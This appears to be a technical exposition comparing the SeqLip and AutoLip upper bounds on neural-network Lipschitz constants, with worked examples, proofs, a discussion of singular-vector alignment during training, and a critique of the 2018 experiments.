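(‖M_3‖ √‖M_2‖) (√‖M_2‖ ‖M_1‖) = ‖M_3‖ ‖M_2‖ ‖M_1‖,

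which is AutoLip's bound.

The formal constant exceeds L if no input produces the masks that maximise the norm. Exact SeqLip exceeds the formal constant if the worst cases of the separate brackets can't occur together. AutoLip exceeds exact SeqLip if the leading singular vectors are misaligned, and SeqLip avoids only this last source of overestimation.

SeqLip gives a bound at least slightly tighter than AutoLip's in almost every network. A factor reaches its maximum ‖Σ̃_{k+1}‖ ‖Σ̃_k‖ only if the mask preserves the length of M_k's leading output direction and the result is a direction that M_{k+1} stretches most. A mask with slopes between 0 and 1 preserves a vector's length only if it leaves the vector unchanged. So if each layer has a single largest singular value, SeqLip equals AutoLip only when the leading output direction of every layer coincides, up to sign, with the leading input direction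 of the next. The maximum gain depends on the angle between these directions and on the remaining singular values.

The guarantee requires the true maximum of every factor, so it doesn't apply to the local search that usually replaces the exact version. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) lists SeqLip among the methods that produce certified global bounds without distinguishing between the two versions.

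### Two weight layers

A network with two weight matrices has no inner layer to cut. SeqLip then has a single factor, and since U_2 and V_1ᵀ don't affect the norm,

‖Σ_2 V_2ᵀ diag(σ_1) U_1 Σ_1‖ = ‖M_2 diag(σ_1) M_1‖.

Exact SeqLip therefore equals the formal constant. For the two-unit network g, both equal 6.40, which is also the true Lipschitz constant, whereas AutoLip gives 9.49.

SeqLip found the true constant of g because g's hidden units have linearly independent weight vectors. When the weight vectors are linearly independent, some input produces any given combination of values in the hidden units, so every mask of zeros and ones is reachable. Exact SeqLip then equals L for a ReLU network with one hidden layer. Linear independence requires at least as many input dimensions as hidden units.

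With fewer inputs than units, some masks may be unreachable. Consider a network with one input and three hidden units:

f(x) = 0.6 ReLU(x + 1) − 0.25 ReLU(x) − 0.25 ReLU(x).

Its weight matrices are M_1 = (1, 1, 1)ᵀ, with norm √3 ≈ 1.732, and M_2 = (0.6, −0.25, −0.25), with norm √0.485 ≈ 0.696. AutoLip multiplies these norms to get 1.206.

The leading singular vectors of the two layers, (1, 1, 1)/1.732 and (0.6, −0.25, −0.25)/0.696, are nearly perpendicular, with a cosine of 0.1/1.206 ≈ 0.083. The first unit contributes 0.497 to this cosine and each of the others contributes −0.207. A mask that keeps the first unit and blocks the others raises the inner product to 0.497, the largest value any mask can give. SeqLip multiplies this by 1.206 to get an estimate of 0.6.

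The eight masks of zeros and ones give the following slopes.

| Units switched on | Slope | Inputs that produce the mask |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | x < −1 |
| first only | 0.6 | −1 < x < 0 |
| all three | 0.1 | x > 0 |
| first and one other | 0.35 | none |
| second or third only | −0.25 | none |
| second and third | −0.5 | none |

The steepest slope in the table is 0.6, which occurs for inputs between −1 and 0. The true Lipschitz constant is therefore 0.6, and SeqLip is exact here even though five of the eight masks are unreachable.

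Without the shift, the first unit computes ReLU(x) like the other two. The three units then always switch on together, and f(x) = 0.1 · ReLU(x), which has a Lipschitz constant of 0.1. SeqLip still gives 0.6, six times too high, because the weight matrices haven't changed and its formula, like the product of norms, contains no biases. Wang and colleagues remark that a method must account for biases to find the true constant.

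Sometimes the unreachable masks cancel the whole advantage over AutoLip. Sbihi, Jan and Couellan (2024), in *MIQCQP reformulation of the ReLU neural networks Lipschitz constant estimation problem*, write the function x − 1 as

ReLU(x − 1) − ReLU(1 − x),

which has slope 1 everywhere. Its weight matrices are (1, −1)ᵀ and (1, −1), so the leading singular vectors coincide, and SeqLip and AutoLip both give 2. That slope would require both units to be on at once, but one is on only for x above 1 and the other only for x below 1. Sbihi and colleagues use the example to show that even a check for reachability has to treat the kink in ReLU with care. At x = 1 both units receive exactly 0, and a test that counts a unit at 0 as possibly on will accept the mask and return 2 as well.

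### What the cut costs in deeper networks

With three or more weight matrices, exact SeqLip can exceed the formal constant by any factor. Let

M_1 = (1, 0)ᵀ, M_2 = the 2 × 2 identity matrix, M_3 = (0, 1),

again without biases. M_1 sends the input to the first of two coordinates, and M_3 takes its output from the second. The identity and the masks are all diagonal, so none of them can move anything from one coordinate to the other. Every masked product is 0, and both the true Lipschitz constant and the formal constant are 0.

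SeqLip gives 1. The best mask lets the first coordinate through in the bracket that contains M_1 and the second coordinate through in the bracket that contains M_3, and both norms are 1. Multiplying these maxima assumes that the vector leaving one bracket can point in the direction to which the next bracket is most sensitive. Here the two directions are perpendicular, and SeqLip has no factor that accounts for the angle between them. AutoLip also gives 1, so SeqLip does not improve the bound here.

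Removing the identity layer in this example doesn't change the network's output, because applying ReLU twice is the same as applying it once. The network then has two weight matrices, and SeqLip is max |(0, 1) diag(σ) (1, 0)ᵀ| = 0, the correct value, while AutoLip remains at 1. So SeqLip, like AutoLip, can give different bounds for two networks that compute the same function.

Combettes and Pesquet prove that the formal constant is at most the norm of the product of the weight matrices, with every entry replaced by its absolute value before multiplying. This cruder bound correctly gives 0 for the example with the identity layer, because it multiplies the matrices before taking a norm. But it ignores all cancellation between weights of opposite sign, so for the three-unit network it gives 0.6 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 1.1, only slightly better than AutoLip's 1.206 and much worse than SeqLip's 0.6. This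 bound and SeqLip's are both valid, so one can compute both and keep the smaller.

### Why masks of zeros and ones are enough

Each factor of SeqLip is a maximum over a cube, with one dimension for each hidden unit. The cube contains infinitely many masks, but the maximum always occurs at a corner, where every slope is 0 or 1.

This follows from convexity. The matrix inside the norm depends linearly on the slopes, so its norm is a convex function of them. Along a line segment, a convex function is largest at one of the two ends. So if all slopes but one are held fixed, moving the remaining slope to whichever of 0 and 1 gives the larger norm can't lower the norm. Repeating this for each slope takes any mask to a corner whose norm is at least as large.

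In the three-unit network, for example, the mask (1/2, 1/2, 1/2) gives a norm of 0.05. Moving the first slope to 1 raises the norm to 0.35, then moving the second to 0 raises it to 0.475, and then moving the third to 0 raises it to 0.6.

The formal constant of a deeper network contains products of slopes from different layers, and such products aren't convex. For example, the product st is 0 at (1, 0) and at (0, 1), but 1/4 halfway between them. Sbihi and colleagues prove that the norm is still convex in each slope separately. The argument above moves only one slope at a time, so it still applies, and the maximum is again at a corner.

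For ReLU, each corner is a mask the network can have, though there may be no input that produces it. Softplus and the sigmoid never have a slope of exactly 0 or 1, but the maximum over the corners is still a valid upper bound for them, because it equals the maximum over the whole range from 0 to 1, which includes all their slopes.

### The cost of trying every mask

A layer with n units has 2ⁿ corners, and an exhaustive search computes one spectral norm for each. Scaman and Virmaux search exhaustively for layers of up to 20 units, which require at most 1,048,576 norms.

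Splitting the chain lets SeqLip search each layer separately, which greatly reduces this work. A network with three hidden layers of 20 units has 60 units, so the formal constant requires a search over 2⁶⁰ ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁸ combinations of masks. In general, the number of combinations is 2 to the power of the total number of units. *Computable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) gives this as the reason a direct calculation is often impossible. With SeqLip, the numbers of combinations for each layer are added instead of multiplied, so the same network needs 3 × 2²⁰, or about 3.1 million, norms.

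Computing time still doubles with each unit added to a layer. A computer that evaluates a thousand norms per second would finish a layer of 20 units in about 17 minutes, one of 30 units in 12 days and one of 40 units in 35 years. The exact method is therefore feasible for layers of up to 20 units, although Fazlyab and colleagues call it intractable even for small networks. Few networks in practical use have layers that narrow.

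No method can avoid this growth in every case unless P = NP. Scaman and Virmaux's hardness proof for L applies to exact SeqLip as well. They take a row of ones for M_2 and let M_1 have the columns h_1, …, h_n, so that

‖M_2 diag(σ) M_1‖² = (h_1ᵀσ)² + … + (h_nᵀσ)².

Maximising a sum of squares like this over a cube is NP-hard, and here the sum is the square of SeqLip's only factor, so computing SeqLip exactly is NP-hard even for one hidden layer. For wider layers, Scaman and Virmaux search locally from one mask to a better one, so the result is no longer guaranteed to be an upper bound.

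## How much misaligned singular vectors can lower the bound

Theorem 3 of Scaman and Virmaux gives an upper bound on exact SeqLip that requires no search over masks. It uses only the leading singular vectors of neighbouring layers and the ratio of each layer's second singular value to its first.

Let u_k be the leading left singular vector of M_k, v_{k+1} the leading right singular vector of M_{k+1}, and r_k the singular-value ratio of M_k. Define the masked alignment of the two layers as

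a_k = max over σ ∈ [0,1]^{n_k} of |⟨σ · v_{k+1}, u_k⟩|.

To compute it, multiply the two vectors entry by entry and add up the positive products and the negative products separately. The total with the larger absolute value is a_k, because the best mask keeps every product of one sign and blocks the others. With its terms rearranged, the theorem is

exact SeqLip ≤ AutoLip × ∏_{k=1}^{K−1} √( a_k² + (r_k + r_{k+1})(1 − a_k²) + r_k r_{k+1} ).

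If the ratios are negligible, each square root is just a_k.

For the two-unit network g(x) = ReLU(3x₁) − ReLU(4x₁ + 5x₂), the vectors are u_1 = (1, 3)/√10 and v_2 = (1, −1)/√2. Their entrywise products are 0.224 and −0.671, so a_1 = 0.671. The first layer has r_1 = 1/3, and the second has r_2 = 0 because its weight matrix has a single row and therefore only one singular value. The theorem lowers the AutoLip bound from 9.49 to 7.55, while exact SeqLip is 6.40. Dropping the ratios and multiplying 9.49 by 0.671 gives 6.36, which is below the true Lipschitz constant of 6.40, so the simplified product is safe only when the ratios are negligible.

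### Proof of the theorem

The matrix in one factor of SeqLip is A = Σ̃_{k+1} V_{k+1}ᵀ D U_k Σ̃_k, where D is any mask. Let t_1 ≥ t_2 ≥ … be the diagonal entries of Σ̃_{k+1} and s_1 ≥ s_2 ≥ … those of Σ̃_k. The entry of A in row i and column j is t_i s_j ⟨v_i, D u_j⟩, where v_i is now the i-th right singular vector of M_{k+1} and u_j the j-th left singular vector of M_k. AutoLip uses t_1 s_1 in place of ‖A‖.

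Split A into its leading entry α, the rest of the first row b, the rest of the first column c, and the remaining block B. For a unit vector with first coordinate x and remaining coordinates y,

‖A(x, y)‖² = (αx + b·y)² + ‖cx + By‖².

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, (αx + b·y)² is at most α² + ‖b‖², and ‖cx + By‖² is at most ‖c‖² + ‖B‖². Therefore

‖A‖² ≤ α² + ‖b‖² + ‖c‖² + ‖B‖².

Now let z = ⟨v_1, D u_1⟩. The four pieces satisfy

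- α² = t_1² s_1² z²,
- ‖b‖² ≤ t_1² s_2² (1 − z²),
- ‖c‖² ≤ t_2² s_1² (1 − z²),
- ‖B‖² ≤ t_2² s_2².

The bound on b holds because the u_j are perpendicular unit vectors, so the squares of the inner products ⟨D v_1, u_j⟩ sum to at most ‖D v_1‖² ≤ 1. The leading square is z², so the others sum to at most 1 − z². The same argument works for c. The bound on B holds because V_{k+1}ᵀ, D and U_k each have norm at most 1.

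Dividing by t_1² s_1² and writing p = (s_2/s_1)² and q = (t_2/t_1)² gives

‖A‖²/(t_1² s_1²) ≤ z² + (p + q)(1 − z²) + pq.

An inner layer contributes the square roots of its singular values to Σ̃, so squaring their ratio gives r. The first and last layers contribute their full singular values, so squaring gives r², which is at most r. The theorem uses r for every layer, which makes the bound simpler but slightly weaker. Using r² in the example above would lower the bound from 7.55 to 6.78.

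If r_k + r_{k+1} is at most 1, the right-hand side grows with z², so it is largest over the masks when |z| = a_k. If the sum exceeds 1, so does the expression under the theorem's square root, and the theorem holds because no factor of SeqLip is greater than the corresponding factor of AutoLip. Multiplying the factors completes the proof.

The proof in the 2018 appendix contains a false step. Scaman and Virmaux put the leading entry, the first row and the first column into one matrix, and claim that ‖A‖² is at most the squared norm of that matrix plus ‖B‖². The 2 × 2 matrix whose entries are all 1/2 is a counterexample. Its norm is 1. Setting its lower right entry to 0 leaves a matrix of norm 0.809, and the removed entry has norm 0.5, so the squares add up to only 0.904. This matrix can occur as a factor of SeqLip, for two layers whose singular values all equal 1 and a mask that blocks one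 of two units. The final inequality is still correct, because the next step replaces the squared norm of the combined matrix with the sum of its squared entries, which is large enough to make up the difference.

### Random singular vectors and the factor π

Lemma 2 of the same paper shows that if the leading singular vectors u and v of two layers are independent random unit vectors with n entries, the masked alignment tends to 1/π ≈ 0.318 as n grows.

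To prove this, write u = U/‖U‖ and v = V/‖V‖, where the entries of U and V are independent standard Gaussian numbers. The sum of the positive products is

( (1/n) Σ max(U_i V_i, 0) ) / ( √((1/n) Σ U_i²) · √((1/n) Σ V_i²) ).

By the law of large numbers, both square roots tend to 1. The numerator tends to the mean of max(U_i V_i, 0), which by symmetry is half the mean of |U_i V_i|. Since |U_i| and |V_i| each have mean √(2/π), this limit is ½ · 2/π = 1/π. The negative products have the same limit in absolute value, so the larger of the two totals also tends to 1/π.

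Without a mask, the inner product of two such vectors tends to 0, so letting the mask vary freely limits how much perpendicular directions can lower the bound.

With negligible ratios, each of the K − 1 activation layers then lowers the bound by a factor of π, so

exact SeqLip ≈ AutoLip/π^{K−1},

and for five weight layers the saving is π⁴ ≈ 97.

The reduction is smaller at ordinary widths. The masked alignment equals (Σ|u_i v_i| + |⟨u, v⟩|)/2, and the inner product ⟨u, v⟩ approaches zero only slowly as n grows. On average, the masked alignment is about 0.36 for 100 units and 0.42 for 20. With five weight layers, the bound would then fall by a factor of about 60 for 100 units and 33 for 20.

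Scaman and Virmaux tested the formula on synthetic networks with 100 units per layer. They built each weight matrix as U diag(1, r, …, r) Vᵀ, with random orthogonal U and V, so that the largest singular value was 1 and the others were r. AutoLip is 1 for every such network, whatever its depth. They plotted SeqLip against the number of layers for several values of r and reported that the theoretical limit is tight when r is small. An exhaustive search over 2¹⁰⁰ masks is impossible, so the plotted values presumably come from the greedy search, which can underestimate SeqLip but not overestimate it.

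### When the singular values lie too close together

The theorem does not improve on AutoLip if two neighbouring ratios sum to 1 or more, because the expression under the square root is then at least a_k² + (1 − a_k²) = 1, however misaligned the singular vectors are.

Scaman and Virmaux note that the ratios may not be small enough in realistic networks, but they give no threshold. One follows from setting every ratio to r and every masked alignment to 1/π. The theorem then improves on AutoLip only if

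(1 − 2r)/π² + 2r + r² < 1,

which requires r < 0.41. The guaranteed saving shrinks quickly well before that point.

| Ratio r | Saving per activation layer | Saving for five weight layers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.14 | 97 |
| 0.01 | 2.89 | 70 |
| 0.1 | 1.85 | 11.8 |
| 0.2 | 1.41 | 4.0 |
| 0.3 | 1.17 | 1.9 |
| 0.4 | 1.01 | 1.04 |

For a network with only two weight matrices, both are end layers, and using r² raises the threshold to about 0.64.

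SeqLip can do better than these guarantees, but its improvement on the synthetic networks is limited. When these networks have three or more weight layers and every unit is switched on, the first row or first column of each factor's matrix has length at least √r. Each activation layer can therefore lower the bound by a factor of at most 1/√r, which is 2.24 at r = 0.2 and 1.58 at r = 0.4.

### Networks at initialization

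Before training, a network's weights are usually independent random numbers. If they are Gaussian, the leading singular vectors of neighbouring layers are independent random directions, as Lemma 2 requires. But the largest singular values of such a matrix are close together. For a 100 × 100 Gaussian matrix, r is about 0.97 according to random matrix theory, so the theorem doesn't guarantee any reduction in the bound between two inner layers.

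With one hidden layer, this can reveal little about SeqLip. Geuchen, Stöger and colleagues (2023), in *Upper and Lower Bounds for the Lipschitz Constant of Random Neural Networks*, study ReLU networks with d inputs, N units per hidden layer and a single output. The hidden layers' weights have variance 2/N and the output weights have variance 1. They prove that with one hidden layer, the true Lipschitz constant is, with high probability, between √d/(4√2) and a fixed multiple of √d, whatever the width.

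AutoLip gives about √2(√N + √d) for such a network, which keeps growing with the width. When N is much larger than d, exact SeqLip is close to √(2N)/π because, as in Lemma 2, the best mask for any input direction keeps the products of one sign. SeqLip thus lowers the bound by nearly the full factor of π, even though the first layer's singular values are almost equal and the theorem guarantees almost no reduction.

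The remaining error is much larger than π. With 10 inputs and 10,000 hidden units, AutoLip is about 146 and SeqLip about 48, but the gradient at a typical input has length √10 ≈ 3.2. Most of the masks that SeqLip maximizes over do not occur for any input, because 10 input dimensions allow at most about 3 × 10³³ different masks on 10,000 units, out of 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 10³⁰¹⁰.

For L hidden layers, Geuchen and colleagues prove that the expected Lipschitz constant is at most a constant times

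(2√2)^L · √L · √(ln(eN/(d + 1))) · √d,

provided N > d + 2. AutoLip grows by the same factor of 2√2 with each extra layer, since that is roughly the norm of a wide square matrix with these weights. The improvement is in the width, where AutoLip's √N gives way to √d and a slowly growing logarithm. Their lower bound for deep networks is √d/4 and requires a width of at least a constant times dL². It doesn't grow with depth, so the two bounds leave open how much of the exponential growth is real.

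### How training aligns linear layers

Scaman and Virmaux argue that leading singular vectors tend to misalign in practice, but they don't measure this. Ji and Telgarsky (2018) show in *Gradient descent aligns the layers of deep linear networks* that training can align them instead. They study networks without activation functions, trained to separate two classes of points, and assume that a straight boundary can separate the classes and that the loss keeps falling towards 0 as the margin grows. Under gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, they prove that |⟨v_{k+1}, u_k⟩| tends to 1 for every pair of neighbouring layers.

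The proof depends on a quantity that training leaves unchanged. Multiplying the loss gradient for M_{k+1} by M_{k+1}ᵀ on the left gives the same matrix as multiplying the gradient for M_k by M_kᵀ on the right. It follows that

M_{k+1}ᵀ M_{k+1} − M_k M_kᵀ

stays at its initial value. The loss has no minimum at finite weights, so the weights grow without limit, and this fixed difference becomes negligible beside the two growing terms. The right singular vectors of M_{k+1} are the eigenvectors of M_{k+1}ᵀ M_{k+1}, and the left singular vectors of M_k are those of M_k M_kᵀ, so the leading ones must line up. The last layer is a single row and has rank 1, which forces every other layer towards rank 1 as well.

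Ji and Telgarsky also bound the alignment at any moment of training:

⟨v_{k+1}, u_k⟩² ≥ 1 − C/‖M_{k+1}‖²,

where C depends only on the initial weights. If C is 3 and the layer's norm has grown to 10, the cosine is at least 0.985. They prove the same limits for ordinary gradient descent with suitably decreasing steps.

In these networks the ratios tend to 0, as Theorem 3 requires, but the masked alignment tends to 1. When alignment is perfect, SeqLip's bound is no lower than AutoLip's, because the mask with every unit on already gives an inner product of 1. The product of the norms approaches the true Lipschitz constant in a linear network, but it can be too large in a ReLU network. For example, both methods give twice the true constant for ReLU(x − 1) − ReLU(1 − x).

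Layers can also stay aligned throughout training, and *On Alignment in Deep Linear Neural Networks* (2020) studies when this happens. In those cases, gradient descent changes the singular values of the inner layers but not their singular vectors.

The conservation law no longer fully holds when there is a ReLU between the layers. A training example leaves the (i, j) entry of M_{k+1}ᵀ M_{k+1} − M_k M_kᵀ unchanged if units i and j are both on or both off, but usually changes it if only one is on. The diagonal entries stay fixed because i and j are the same unit. Gradient flow therefore preserves the balance between each unit's incoming and outgoing weights, apart from biases, but this doesn't determine the singular vectors.

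A similar balance can still serve as a test of alignment in nonlinear networks. *A preference for local interaction between layers emerges during training* (2026) treats two neighbouring layers as aligned if M_{k+1}ᵀ M_{k+1} equals M_k M_kᵀ plus a term for the bias. The layers then have the same nonzero singular values and, if those values are distinct, the same corresponding singular vectors. In the paper's experiments, the bias term added at most 0.7 percent of the squared largest singular value along the leading direction.

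### Alignment in trained nonlinear networks

The cosine c between two leading singular vectors limits how much SeqLip can lower the bound. The masked alignment lies between |c| and (1 + |c|)/2, because Σ|u_i v_i| is at most 1 for unit vectors. At c = 0.9, SeqLip can lower the bound by at most a factor of 1.11 at that activation layer. At c = 0, it lowers the bound by at least a factor of 2 if the ratios are negligible. For wide layers whose entries behave like correlated Gaussian numbers, a cosine of 0.5 gives a masked alignment of about 0.61, which lowers the bound by a factor of about 1.6.

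The broadest measurements show weak alignment. Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, a thesis that includes joint work from 2024, tracked neighbouring layers during the training of four networks:

- VGG-16, a convolutional image classifier;
- a UNet that generates images of digits;
- an LSTM for speech recognition;
- a transformer language model.

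For each pair of layers he computed |⟨u_i, v_i⟩|, matching the i-th left singular vector of one layer with the i-th right singular vector of the next, and averaged the first ten values. The leading vectors became slightly aligned soon after training began, and the alignment then became more diffuse. In the transformer, this alignment appeared between the query and key matrices, which have no activation function between them.

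These measurements support the premise behind SeqLip, though the average isn't quite the quantity used in Theorem 3. When the ratios are small, only the leading pair matters, and averaging over ten pairs could hide a large cosine for that pair. The average also misses cases where the leading output direction of one layer aligns with, say, the second input direction of the next.

The training data and settings also affect alignment. Yunis trained a fully connected network, a VGG and an LSTM on true labels and on random ones. With true labels, the middle layers stayed aligned throughout training, even without weight decay (shrinking all weights slightly at each step). With random labels, alignment appeared and then vanished. The effect was strong in the fully connected network and weaker in the other two. Strong weight decay produced tight alignment among the leading vectors only in the transformer,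 at the highest setting he tried.

*Formation of Representations in Neural Networks* (2024) reports much closer agreement, but for a different quantity. It correlates six matrices built from a layer's weights, activations and gradients, and finds that the correlations are nearly perfect in intermediate layers when weight decay is not too small. Correlations between whole matrices don't give the angle between the leading singular vectors of neighbouring weight matrices, so this result doesn't contradict Yunis's.

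SeqLip may therefore save least on fully connected networks trained on meaningful labels, although these are the networks to which it applies most directly.

### Singular-value ratios after training

Training tends to pull the largest singular values away from the rest. Yunis found that they grew disproportionately in all four of his main networks. This doesn't necessarily make r small, because r depends only on the top two singular values, and several of the largest can grow together.

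*Unifying Low Dimensional Spectra in Deep Learning* (2024) gives a reason to expect this. It plots the spectrum of an intermediate layer in classifiers trained on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. The plots show K outliers above the bulk of the spectrum, where K is the number of classes. With ten outliers, the clear gap comes after the tenth singular value, and the ratio of the second to the first may still be close to 1.

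Ji and Telgarsky's experiment on AlexNet also measured singular values, not the alignment between layers. They trained the network on CIFAR-10 and divided the spectral norm of each of its three fully connected layers by the Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of all squared singular values. The ratios were well above their smallest possible values of about 0.03, 0.02 and 0.32. They call this a reduced form of the alignment phenomenon, but each ratio comes from a single matrix. A ratio close to 1 would imply a small r, and it would have to exceed 0.93 to prove that r is below 0.41.

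The spectra of trained transformers and fully connected networks have a bulk and a heavy tail, which Olsen, Fatehmanesh and colleagues (2025) explain in *From SGD to Spectra* with a model of random training steps. A heavy tail makes a small r possible but not typical. If the squared singular values were independent draws from a distribution in which the chance of exceeding a large value λ falls as 1/λ, the median r would be 0.71, and only about one layer in six would have an r below 0.41. This is a rough guide at best, because the singular values in Olsen and colleagues' model repel one another and so are not independent.

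## What the 2018 experiments found

Scaman and Virmaux tested SeqLip on small fully connected networks with two inputs, convolutional classifiers of handwritten digits, and AlexNet. SeqLip's estimate was always lower than AutoLip's, by a factor of 1.5 to 8. Only the two-input networks allow a comparison with a value close to the true Lipschitz constant, and SeqLip's estimates for them were 3 to 144 times higher than that value.

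### Networks with two inputs

Scaman and Virmaux trained the small networks with a squared-error loss to fit a random smooth function of two variables, drawn from a Gaussian process (a probability distribution over functions). The networks had 4, 5, 7 or 10 weight layers, with 20 ReLU units in each hidden layer. This width is small enough to search every mask, so the SeqLip values below are exact.

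The grid search gives a lower bound on L, because a grid can miss small linear pieces between its points and steep regions beyond its edges. The last column is therefore an upper bound on how much SeqLip overestimates the true constant.

| Weight layers | AutoLip | SeqLip | Grid search | AutoLip ÷ SeqLip | SeqLip ÷ grid search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 33.04 | 21.47 | 6.56 | 1.54 | 3.3 |
| 5 | 134.4 | 72.87 | 7.1 | 1.84 | 10.3 |
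| 7 | 294.6 | 130.2 | 6.51 | 2.26 | 20 |
| 10 | 19,248 | 2,463 | 17.1 | 7.81 | 144 |

A network with K weight layers has K − 1 activation layers, so the average gain per activation layer is the (K − 1)-th root of the total gain. For the four networks, this average is 1.15, 1.17, 1.15 and 1.26, far below the ideal factor of π.

No valid bound could have improved on AutoLip by a factor of π per activation layer on any of these networks. For the ten-layer network, dividing AutoLip's 19,248 by π⁹ gives 0.65, but the network has a slope of at least 17.1 somewhere. The corresponding division gives 1.07, 1.38 and 0.31 for the other three networks, all below their grid values. The possible improvement was at most 1.7 to 2.2 per activation layer, depending on the network, which is a fairer standard than π for SeqLip's 1.15 to 1.26.

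Scaman and Virmaux report neither the alignment nor the singular-value ratios of the trained networks, so their results don't show which of the two kept the gain small.

### Why the gain and the remaining gap both grow with depth

AutoLip's bound is a product with one spectral norm per layer. The geometric mean of these norms was between 2.2 and 2.7 in all four networks, so the bound grew quickly with depth. There is no reason to expect the true constant to grow the same way, because every network was fitting the same kind of function, whose steepness doesn't depend on the number of layers. From 4 to 10 layers, AutoLip's bound grew by a factor of 583, while the grid value grew by a factor of 2.6.

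Suppose AutoLip overestimates L by a factor of e per activation layer, and SeqLip reduces this by a factor of g. Then the total gain is g^{K−1}, and the remaining overestimate is (e/g)^{K−1}. Both grow with depth if g is between 1 and e. In the ten-layer network, e is 2.183 and g is 1.257, so the remaining overestimate is 1.737^9, which is the 144 in the table.

AutoLip's estimate for this network was 3.05 orders of magnitude too high. SeqLip's estimate was 0.89 orders of magnitude lower, which removed 29 percent of the overestimate on a log scale. For the other three networks, SeqLip removed between 21 and 27 percent, so the share was roughly the same at every depth.

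These numbers come from very few networks, and the gain can vary a lot between networks of the same size. An earlier version of Scaman and Virmaux's paper includes another five-layer network with 20 units per layer, trained on 2,000 points. For this network, AutoLip gave 253, SeqLip 59.7 and the grid search 5.3. SeqLip's gain was therefore 4.2, compared with 1.8 for the five-layer network in the table. But SeqLip's estimate was still about 11 times the grid value, compared with 10 times for the one in the table, so the larger gain came from a looser AutoLip bound.

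The size of SeqLip's improvement also depends on the baseline. The earlier version gives 4,240 as the product of the layers' Frobenius norms. SeqLip improves on that by a factor of 71, although its own estimate is the same whichever baseline is used.

Neither bound is reliable for ranking networks by sensitivity. When depth increased from 5 to 7 layers, AutoLip more than doubled and SeqLip rose by almost 80 percent, while the grid value fell slightly.

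### Convolutional networks on MNIST

The digit classifiers consist entirely of convolutions, with a ReLU after each one except the last. The smallest has four layers with 32, 64, 128 and 10 output channels, and it classified 99.14 percent of the test images correctly. The deeper ones have extra 64-channel layers in the middle.

On 28 × 28 images, the hidden layers of the smallest network have 4,608, 1,600 and 512 units, far too many for an exhaustive search. Scaman and Virmaux instead used Greedy SeqLip with at most the 200 largest singular values of each layer, so the results are estimates without a guarantee.

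For the four-layer network, AutoLip gave an estimate of 174 and Greedy SeqLip gave 86, which is lower by a factor of 2.0. For the ten-layer network, the factor was 5.4. The geometric average per activation layer was 1.26 at four layers and 1.21 at ten, so the total reduction grew because the deeper network had more activation layers, even though the reduction at each was slightly smaller on average.

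It is much harder to tell how close these figures are to the true Lipschitz constants. For the four-layer network, simulated annealing found a Jacobian norm of 25.5, and the earlier version of the paper concludes that the true constant probably lies between 25 and 86. If so, Greedy SeqLip's estimate was at most 3.4 times the true constant, similar to the result for the four-layer network with two inputs.

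But 25.5 is weak evidence of where in that range the constant lies. On the earlier five-layer network, which had only two inputs, annealing reached only 2.9, while the grid search found 5.3. A grid search can't show how much annealing missed on MNIST, because each image has 784 pixels and even two values per pixel would give about 10²³⁶ grid points.

Piat, Fadili and colleagues (2022), in *Towards an Evaluation of Lipschitz Constant Estimation Algorithms*, tested a random search on networks built to have a Lipschitz constant of exactly 1. The search sampled pairs of inputs and kept the largest ratio of output change to input change as a lower bound. Its accuracy depended only on the input dimension, and the bound got worse as the dimension grew unless the number of samples grew too. This search is cruder than annealing on the Jacobian norm, because a random pair also has to differ in the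 right direction, while the Jacobian norm at a point already accounts for the best direction. Annealing still has to find the right point, which also gets harder as the dimension grows.

A large gap between the annealing and SeqLip estimates can mean that SeqLip is loose or that the annealing search missed the network's steepest regions. The 2018 results aren't enough to tell which is the case for the deeper convolutional networks.

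### AlexNet

AutoLip gave 3.62 × 10⁷ for AlexNet, and Greedy SeqLip with 200 singular values per layer gave 5.45 × 10⁶. The second figure is smaller by a factor of 6.6, or 1.31 for each of the seven activation layers. This is the largest per-layer gain in the published experiments, but using greedy search can overstate it.

A bound this large is of little use for certifying a classifier. If the highest score exceeds the second highest by 10, a constant of 5.45 × 10⁶ guarantees an unchanged prediction only for perturbations shorter than about 1.3 × 10⁻⁶. With pixel values between 0 and 1, changing one colour value of one pixel by 1/255 is a perturbation about 3,000 times as long.

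The AutoLip figure may not be a valid upper bound. Like Szegedy and colleagues, Scaman and Virmaux give max-pooling a Lipschitz constant of 1, but the constant is 2 for AlexNet's overlapping patches, as Avant and Morgansen confirm in *Analytical bounds on the local Lipschitz constants of ReLU networks* (2021). AlexNet has three such pooling layers, so if the 2018 calculation used 1 for each, the correct product is eight times larger, about 2.9 × 10⁸.

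Pooling also complicates SeqLip. Its formula puts a diagonal mask between two weight matrices, but a pooling layer reduces the number of coordinates, so a diagonal matrix can't represent it. The 2018 paper gives no formula for this case.

Avant and Morgansen ran SeqLip on AlexNet and got 1.74 × 10⁸, 32 times the 2018 figure. The missing factor of 8 for pooling could explain part of the difference, and different weights or a different search could explain the rest. Szegedy and colleagues' product of 7.9 × 10⁵ is lower than even the 2018 SeqLip figure, presumably because their copy of the network had different weights. So the variation between trained copies of one architecture can be larger than any improvement from SeqLip.

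### The reviewers' objections

All three reviewers of Scaman and Virmaux's NeurIPS submission recommended accepting it, but two criticised the experiments. One called them "very minimal" and asked for many more models. The other objected that the fully connected network had too few inputs, that the convolutional network was rather shallow and that the SeqLip figure for AlexNet was still too large. This reviewer also noted that Scaman and Virmaux claimed an improvement of up to a factor of 10 in their conclusion, when the largest in the experiments was about 6.

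The published version partly addresses this by adding networks of up to ten layers, and the largest gain rises to 7.8. The fully connected networks still have only two inputs, so that a grid search can be run for comparison.

The reviewer who wanted more models also doubted that SeqLip improves enough on AutoLip. SeqLip's estimates are lower by about one order of magnitude, but the reviewer thought AutoLip's were probably too high by much more than that. In the published table, AutoLip's estimate for the ten-layer network is three orders of magnitude above the grid value, which supports this objection.

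One reviewer worried about how much computation the singular value decompositions would need in wide layers. Using only the 200 leading singular vectors reduces the computation, but large images still require a lot of time and memory. The first layer of VGG-16, an image classifier with 16 weight layers, has about 3.2 million output values, so storing 200 left singular vectors for that layer takes 642 million numbers. Avant and Morgansen stopped their SeqLip run on VGG-16 after 48 hours without a result. Their own bound, which is local to one image and uses only the leading singular vectors, took 52 minutes.

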